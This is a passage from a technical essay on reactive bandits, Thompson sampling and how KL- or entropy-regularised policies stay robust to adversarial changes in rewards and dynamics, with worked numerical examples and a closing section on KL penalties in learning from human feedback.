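A player usually doesn't know the bandit's beta in advance, but it can learn about beta by changing its own strategy. If it always pulled an arm with the same probability, it could not tell a hostile bandit from a bad arm. In the Gaussian example with beta = −1, the second arm averages −0.6 when the player pulls it with probability 0.1, and −2.2 when the probability is 0.5. The mean therefore changes by −4 per unit of probability, and dividing this by the arm's variance of 4 gives the bandit's beta of −1.

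Ortega and colleagues automate this with Bayesian filtering and Thompson sampling. The filter keeps a probability distribution over the bandit's possible attitudes and reward parameters, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each reward. In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the player draws one set of parameters at random from this distribution, works out the best strategy for a bandit with those parameters, and uses it for the next round. The draws vary a lot at first, so the player tries many strategies, but they become more similar as evidence accumulates. According to Ortega's page *Thompson Sampling & Bayesian Control Rule*, he and Braun had derived the method in 2010 from a principle of minimum relative entropy, before he knew it by Thompson's name.

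In the 2015 simulations, the learner quickly found the bandit's true attitude, and the learner's strategy converged to the optimal mixture. UCB1's pull frequencies did not converge to the optimum. Ortega and colleagues also report that their method differs qualitatively from well-known algorithms in policy pseudo-regret, a version of policy regret based on expected rewards.

The reconstructed model suggests why UCB1 does poorly. Its past rewards determine its next pull, so a bandit with access to its strategy can predict exactly which arm it will pull. At beta = −2, the arms of the Gaussian example would give average rewards of −1.8 and −8.2 whenever UCB1 pulled them. UCB1 would settle on the first arm and average −1.8, while the optimal mixture averages −1.48. More data wouldn't help, because UCB1 can't randomize between the arms.

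The comparison gives the new method some advantage, because the simulated bandits had a true attitude parameter and the learner was built to look for one. UCB1 assumes that the arms don't react, so it was bound to have trouble. The experiment shows that the attitude can be learned when the model is right, but a learner facing a different kind of opponent might become confident in an attitude that doesn't exist.

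*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach to opponents that the agent can't model exactly. Its agent can keep a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and it chooses the action with the best worst case. It picks the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled a box with money only if it expected the agent to leave a second box alone. Ortega's player instead makes a single assumption about how the bandit reacts. If the assumption is right, the player can take full advantage of a friendly bandit, which a player preparing for the worst may not do.

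### Can the player tell that a bandit is reacting?

Ortega and Lee also suggest a test that doesn't require the player to estimate beta. If a bandit isn't reactive, then once we know which arm the player pulled, also knowing the player's strategy shouldn't help us predict where the reward was. The test measures whether it does help using mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the two-armed example, suppose the player has just pulled arm 1. With the indifferent bandit, the reward is there 40% of the time, whether the player tossed a coin or was certain to pull that arm. With the most hostile bandit, it is there 40% of the time after a coin toss but only 8% after a certain pull. The mutual information is therefore positive, and Ortega and Lee conclude that the bandit must be able to "spy" on the player's strategy.

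That conclusion is too strong if the player learns as it goes. If arm 1 gets better over time for reasons unrelated to the player, and the player responds by pulling it more often, its strategy will predict the rewards even though the bandit isn't reacting to it. The player could avoid this by choosing its strategies at random, independently of what has happened so far. Even then, the test detects only that the bandit reacts, not whether it is friendly or hostile.

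It is also unclear how a bandit would know the player's exact probabilities. Ortega and Legg suggest past experience or spying, and they show that the same objective can describe two players who draw on shared background information. Aryal and colleagues give more everyday examples, such as drivers who anticipate how an autonomous car will behave and users who adapt to a recommendation system. These people know only how the system generally behaves, which is less than the model requires. If a bandit saw only how often the player pulled each arm overall, it could not distinguish the coin-tosser from the player that pulls each arm 500 times in a row, and the differences in the two-armed example would disappear.

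Learning an attitude also takes many rounds, while the model describes only one. Ortega and Legg acknowledge that learning therefore needs further assumptions, such as that the bandit's behaviour is stationary. Thompson sampling can do badly when that behaviour changes. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) introduces an algorithm that puts less effort into gathering information that will soon be out of date. It outperformed Thompson sampling in every changing environment simulated in the paper. Sometimes the player itself causes the change. In Sato and Ito's *Influential Bandits* (2025), pulling one arm can alter the later rewards of others.

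A real opponent might also change its attitude on purpose. A person running a confidence trick, for example, could act friendly for 500 rounds to make the player predictable and then turn hostile. The better the player has learned the earlier attitude, the more it can lose. Ortega's bandit would never do this, because it reacts to each round's strategy and its reactions don't take later rounds into account.

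## What does this work offer robust and risk-sensitive agents?

A robust agent still does reasonably well when its model of the world is wrong. A risk-sensitive agent considers how much its payoff varies as well as its average payoff. Engineers and economists used imaginary opponents to design both kinds long before 2014, so the value of Ortega's work here depends on what the opponents in his models can change.

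### What can the adversary change?

The adversary in Ortega and Lee's theorem changes the rewards of the agent's actions. The reactive bandit of 2015 changes the reward distribution in response to the player's policy. In robust control, the opponent usually changes the dynamics, meaning the probabilities of what happens after the agent acts.

Robust control is the oldest of these ideas. As Ortega and Lee note, economists adopted its methods to study people whose models may be wrong, and they cite the 2008 book *Robustness* by Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent. In the standard form of that approach, a decision maker has a model p0 of the possible outcomes y, and an imaginary opponent replaces it with a worse one, q, at a price θ:

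value = min over q of { Σ q(y) U(y) + θ Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p0(y)) }

The solution is the certainty equivalent with the environment's beta set to −1/θ. Risk-sensitive control uses the same formula, so an agent that distrusts its model in this way makes the same choices as one that dislikes risk.

Suppose an agent can take a sure payoff of 0.4 or bet on a coin that pays 1 or 0. A maximiser that trusts the coin to be fair always bets. If it gives the environment a beta of −2, it values the bet at only 0.283 and always takes the sure payoff. The agent in the 2014 theorem, with its own beta at 2 and equal priors, bets 55% of the time. It still values the coin at 0.5, because its adversary can change what betting pays but not the odds of the coin. Randomising therefore doesn't make it cautious about chance, which would require a second, negative beta for the environment. With that beta at −2, it would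 bet 44% of the time.

The 2014 result therefore extended the older theory. It showed that a penalty on the agent's policy, which researchers had introduced for other reasons, can also be interpreted as an opponent that changes the rewards.

### Unknown odds

The opponent can also act on the agent's beliefs about which model is right, as in Ortega and colleagues' two-box puzzle about model uncertainty. In the puzzle, the agent lowers its valuation of the box with the unknown mix but not the one with the known mix, so it dislikes not knowing the odds but doesn't mind risk itself.

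All of these calculations need a list of outcomes and their probabilities. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), a DeepMind team that included Ortega, removed this requirement in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent keeps an estimate v of what a gamble is worth and updates it after each payoff r:

change in v = 2 × step size × (r − v) / (1 + exp(−beta (r − v)))

When beta is zero, this is the ordinary rule that moves the estimate v a fixed fraction of the way towards each payoff. When beta is negative, payoffs below the estimate move it more than payoffs above it. If the payoffs follow a bell curve, the estimate settles around the mean plus beta/2 times the variance, which is exactly the certainty equivalent. For other payoffs, the rule only approximates the certainty equivalent. On the coin with payoffs of 1 or 0, with beta at −2, the estimate would settle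 around 0.22, while the certainty equivalent is 0.283.

### Which changed rewards are safe?

Brekelmans and colleagues took the 2014 theorem furthest. They asked which changes in the rewards a regularised policy can withstand. With D(x) again as the fall in action x's reward and beta as the agent's, the robust set contains every change that satisfies

Σ p0(x) exp(beta D(x)) ≤ 1

If the new rewards are in this set, the policy's average reward is at least its free energy under the old rewards. This follows from the adversary's penalty, (1/beta)(Σ p0(x) exp(beta D(x)) − 1). Whatever costs the adversary picks, the agent's average reward plus this penalty is at least the free energy. Inside the set the penalty is zero or negative, so the average reward alone must be at least the free energy.

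This deals with a problem in the original game, where the value could include a penalty the agent never received. In the two-action example, subtracting 1 from both payoffs gives a sum of 7.39, so the guarantee doesn't cover that reduction.

With payoffs of 1 and 0, equal priors and the agent's beta at 2, the guaranteed value is 0.717.

| New rewards | Sum | In the set? | Optimal mixture earns | Always taking the first action earns |
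|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (no change) | 1.000 | Yes | 0.881 | 1 |
| 0.717 and 0.717 | 1.000 | Yes | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| 0.7 and 1 | 0.979 | Yes | 0.736 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 and 0 | 1.010 | No | 0.872 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 and 0 | 1.613 | No | 0.528 | 0.6 |

The unchanged rewards lie on the edge of the set, so if one reward falls, another must rise. If the first falls to 0.7, the second must rise to at least 0.863. The first cannot fall below 0.653, however much the second rises.

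A policy can still earn at least its free energy when the rewards are outside the set. With rewards of 0.99 and 0, for example, the mixture earns well over its free energy of 0.717. The set excludes these rewards because the guarantee must hold for every policy, including the prior policy, which has a free energy of 0.5 but would earn 0.495. Outside the set, a policy still earns at least its free energy minus (1/beta) times the logarithm of the sum. For the mixture with rewards of 0.6 and 0, this weaker floor is 0.478.

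In the table, the mixture beats the deterministic policy only where the second action has become the better one. The mixture protects the agent against being wrong about which action is best.

Stronger regularisation (a smaller beta) widens the set. At beta = 0.5, it includes rewards of 0.6 and 0.6, which it excludes at beta = 2. But the optimal policy now takes the first action only 62% of the time, and its guaranteed value is 0.562. As beta goes to infinity, the set allows no reward to fall, while as beta nears zero, it allows any change that doesn't lower the average reward under the prior.

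### What if an action disappears?

The same policy also does fairly well against an opponent that removes actions instead of changing their rewards. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality*, Braun and Ortega (2014) have the agent first assign probabilities to the actions. The opponent then deletes some actions, and the agent draws from the rest in the same proportions as before. They prove that the agent's average payoff is within (1/beta) log(1/p0) of the payoff of the best surviving action, where beta is the agent's inverse temperature and p0 is that action's prior probability.

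Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, with equal priors and beta set to 2. Its probabilities are 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08. If the opponent deletes the first action, the agent takes the second 83% of the time and averages 0.67, which is 0.13 below the best reward still available. The theorem allows a gap of up to 0.55. A deterministic agent would have put all its probability on the deleted action and been left with no plan.

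The result holds because the ratio between two actions' probabilities doesn't depend on the other actions, so after a deletion the agent is left with exactly the policy it would have chosen from the shorter list. The result also requires the agent to learn which actions are gone before it draws one.

### Many steps

Ortega and Lee's adversary penalizes a complete plan, so the penalty doesn't show at which step the adversary would interfere. Brekelmans and colleagues let the adversary choose a separate set of reward changes in each state. Their calculation replaces an action's reward with its total value, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The adversary's worst change to an action's reward is then the action's value minus the state's value, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. This change leaves the agent indifferent between its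 actions in each state.

Suppose the agent can stop and receive 0.5, or continue to a second state where it chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0. Its beta is 2, its priors are equal, and there is no discounting. The second state is worth 0.717, so the agent first chooses between 0.5 and 0.717. It continues 61% of the time, and the first state is worth 0.620. The adversary subtracts 0.097 from the value of continuing and adds 0.120 to the value of stopping. If the agent continues, the adversary subtracts another 0.283 from the better payoff.

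Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world. An agent gets +5 for reaching a pill, −1 for stepping in water and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. They trained it with three strengths of regularisation and plotted the worst-case reward changes for every move. In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. Strong regularisation makes the agent spread its moves and withstand large changes, but lowers its guaranteed value. When regularisation is weak, the agent behaves almost deterministically and the adversary can make only small changes. They confirmed that each policy was optimal by checking for indifference in every state. The experiment shows which reward changes the adversary would choose, but it doesn't test how the agents perform when rewards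 really change.

Part of the mathematics comes from *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021), in which Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka prove a more general duality that holds for any concave objective over the states and actions an agent visits. That includes imitation learning, where the agent copies demonstrations and has no reward function. They also show that a regularised policy is an ordinary optimal policy for the adversary's worst-case rewards, which they call "particularly striking". With a KL penalty, this result is less informative than it sounds. In the two-action example, both worst-case rewards are 0.717, so every policy is optimal for them.

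### A disagreement about entropy

Many learning algorithms reward the entropy, or randomness, of an agent's policy instead of penalising the policy's distance from a prior. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, derived a robust set for such agents. Oddly, this set excluded the original reward function and shrank as the entropy bonus grew, as if more randomness made an agent less robust.

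Brekelmans and colleagues traced both to a missing constant. With a uniform prior, the KL divergence equals the logarithm of the number of actions minus the entropy, so the two objectives produce the same policy but different values. In the two-action example, the entropy version is worth 1.063, which is 0.347 more than the free energy. No policy can earn 1.063 from rewards of 1 and 0, so those rewards can't be in a set that guarantees it. The set contains only rewards higher than the originals. A larger bonus raises the guaranteed value and moves the set further from the original rewards.

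Putting the prior back into the constraint solves the problem. The set then includes the original rewards again, and it grows with stronger regularisation. Only the guaranteed value changes, and the agent stays the same.

Eysenbach and Levine's own experiments fit the corrected version better. When they knocked a puck off course partway through a pushing task, only the agent with the largest entropy bonus coped with the bigger disturbances. But the disturbances changed the dynamics, so the result is only indirect evidence about rewards.

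One of their warnings also still holds after the correction. They write that maximum-entropy learning "is not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on", which in context refers to changes in the dynamics. In their theorem, the agent trains on a more pessimistic reward function to guarantee good performance on the original one when the dynamics change. The pessimistic function is based on the logarithm of the original reward plus a term for how unpredictable the next state is. That term can be hard to compute without a good model of the environment.

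### Changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine offer experimental evidence that randomised training helps against physical changes. They trained agents to insert a peg into a hole, then used an optimiser to find the worst place to move the hole. For small shifts, both the standard agent and the maximum-entropy agent succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded, and beyond that neither did. The standard agent always took the same route, while the maximum-entropy agent had learned several.

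Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, work in the opposite direction. The designer first specifies which rewards and transition probabilities are possible, then derives the penalty from them. If only the rewards are uncertain, a penalty on the policy is enough. If the transitions are uncertain too, the penalty must also depend on the values of future states, because the harm from ending up in the wrong state depends on that state's value. A regularised agent is faster than standard robust methods because it doesn't have to solve a worst-case problem at every update.

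Starting from the set of possible reward functions helps a designer who knows what might go wrong. Eysenbach and Levine tried something similar on ten bandit problems, each with five arms and five possible reward functions. They searched for a single reward function that would make a maximum-entropy agent robust to all five. Their method reached 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing at random and 56% for planning with each arm's lowest reward.

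Brekelmans and colleagues compare their work with these papers in a table, of which these are the main entries:

| Work | Many steps | Robust set | Penalty | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega and Lee | No | No | KL divergence | Yes |
| Eysenbach and Levine | Yes | Yes | Entropy | No |
| Husain and colleagues | Yes | No | Any convex penalty | No |
| Derman and colleagues | Yes | Yes, chosen by the designer | Derived from the set | No |
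| Brekelmans and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Any convex penalty | Yes |

The comparison has no column for changed dynamics, which the papers by Eysenbach and Levine and by Derman and colleagues address better than the other three. An engineer worried about a slippery floor or a heavier load would find those two papers more useful than the line of work that began in 2014.

### Learned rewards

Robustness to errors in the reward matters most when nobody can write the reward function down. Brekelmans and colleagues mention agents that infer their rewards from human preferences, where the estimated reward is bound to contain errors. Developers train language models this way and commonly add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the penalty is meant to stop the model from over-optimising the learned reward. The beta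 in that text is one divided by Ortega's, so a larger value keeps the model closer to the starting model.

The robust set shows more exactly which errors such a penalty can protect against. Within the set, an action's reward can fall by at most (1/beta) log(1/p0), where p0 is the action's prior probability and beta is the agent's, in Ortega's sense. At beta = 2, this limit is 0.347 for an action with a prior probability of 0.5, and 3.45 for one with a prior probability of 0.001. The guarantee therefore covers the largest errors for answers that the starting model rarely gives, and a learned reward is probably least reliable for those answers.

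Suppose the learned reward overrates one such rare answer by 1 and is right about everything else. Strictly speaking, this error is outside the set, because no other reward rises to offset it, but it lowers the guaranteed value by only 0.003. The same error on an answer that the starting model gave half the time would lower the guaranteed value by 0.717.
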